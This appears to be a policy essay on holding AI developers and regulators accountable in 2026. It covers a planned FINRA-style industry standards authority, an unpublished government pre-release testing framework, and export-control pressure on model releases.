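In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that industry and the Trump administration might soon agree on a regulator like FINRA. It argued that the design choices then being made would determine whether such a regulator worked. The authority that the companies later planned would have no basis in statute, and no agency could reject its rules or overturn its penalties. Developers would not have to join, and an expelled company could keep selling its models, though it might lose some customers.

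The companies could make up for some of this by contract. Each could agree to pay a fine if it broke a standard, and a court could enforce that promise. But a contract would bind only the companies that chose to sign it, and one that limited how fast they developed AI would carry the antitrust risks of any agreement between rivals.

An outsider would have even fewer options. If the authority wrote a test that unfairly failed a small developer's model, the developer could complain to the founders or sue. The plastic tubing maker sued after the steel companies voted down its product, but it waited years for the Supreme Court to settle the matter.

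### Washington's unpublished rules for testing AI models

Government control can be hard to question too. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a voluntary framework for AI testing. Developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). The order included a clause denying that it authorised any licensing requirement. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but refused to publish it.

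By then officials had already used export controls to restrict a company's models. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before the company could make its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, available to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Anthropic withdrew both models from public use. Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. The government never published the letter in the Federal Register, its official journal of rules and notices, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

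OpenAI avoided such an order by cooperating. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. The administration approved a wider release in early July.

According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The government now influences what standards a model must meet, who can use it first and when the public can have it. A company can refuse a request, but it knows what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that often opposes Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the arrangement as involuntary licensing in practice.

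Just Security, a legal website, emphasised that the order's terms were voluntary and argued that courts would quickly block a real permit system unless Congress had authorised it. This is a good reason to doubt that the government could openly require a licence for every model. Companies have less protection against informal pressure, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge. The letter to Anthropic reportedly relied on an export control law that exempts most such decisions from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency in court. The clearest test would be for a company to refuse a request and release its model anyway, but none is known to have done so.

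Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether officials treat companies alike. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one political party early access to a powerful model, or who delays a company while approving a competitor in which he has invested. It has no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if either had. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the administration as intervening case by case, without clear rules.

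De Mooy thinks that testing powerful models before release is reasonable, and that the government could explain much more without helping attackers. Export rules already state how strong encryption or how fast a computer must be before controls apply, while officials keep their assessment methods secret. The government could likewise publish the abilities that trigger a review of a model, and set a deadline for a decision. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to go further and consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict dangerous models. Officials would have to disclose how they used it, companies could go to court, and Congress might be able to overrule the decision.

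In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read the framework. It was also unclear whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had lost access to some new models the month before, and there was no published rule it could check to find out why.

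### Who can impose a cost?

Grant and Keohane list seven ways to hold power to account in world politics. Superiors can discipline their staff, and governments can supervise an organisation they created. Funders can withhold money, and courts can punish or restrain. Investors and customers can go elsewhere, other organisations can stop cooperating, and the wider public can think less of whoever has behaved badly. The table applies their list to four of the cases and combines the first two ways as public oversight.

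| | **UN clusters** | **Sudan's response rooms** | **FINRA** | **US model testing** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Peers** | Weak; agencies avoid criticising one another | Fairly strong; rooms share budgets and reports | Limited; brokers sit on its board | None in public view |
| **Market** | Weak; people in need have few alternatives | Weak, for the same reason | Weak; brokers cannot choose another regulator | Indirect; foreign customers can switch to Chinese models |
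| **Reputation** | Matters to donors; reviews seldom name who failed | Strong among neighbours | Moderate; rules and most penalties are public | Limited by secrecy |
| **Law** | Weak; the UN has broad legal immunity | Weak in wartime | Strong; statute and appeals to court | Limited court review |
| **Funders** | Strong; governments can withhold money | Strong; donors can stop paying | Weak; members must pay fees | Congress controls agencies' budgets |
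| **Public oversight** | Clear on paper, weak in practice | Little; armed authorities are often hostile | Strong; the SEC reviews rules and penalties | Congress can demand answers |

Grant and Keohane rated the overall constraints on multilateral organisations as strong, which counts in favour of official forums. They thought networks of officials from different governments were much less constrained, because these officials answer mainly to one another. Heath's evidence does not contradict this, but it shows that donors and governments may have most of the control over a multilateral organisation while disaster victims have very little. In the response rooms, by contrast, neighbours could question the volunteers, though nobody in Sudan could restrain the donors.

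The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would begin with few of these constraints. Its founders would probably also be its main funders, so any dispute over money would stay among the companies it judged. Grant and Keohane found that reputation constrains firms with well-known consumer brands more than it does anonymous ones. OpenAI and Google have such brands, but their customers could react to a failure only if they heard about it. The board committees promised in the White House accord could discipline executives, but would still answer to the company.

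The companies could copy some of FINRA's procedures without waiting for Congress. They could publish draft standards, answer objections in writing and let people they cannot dismiss hear appeals. They could also fill most of the authority's board seats with people from outside the industry, much as FINRA's board has more public members than industry members. A company that disliked a ruling could still leave the authority. Government agencies and other large customers could make leaving more expensive by refusing to buy from developers outside it, but should do so only if any developer that met its standards could join.
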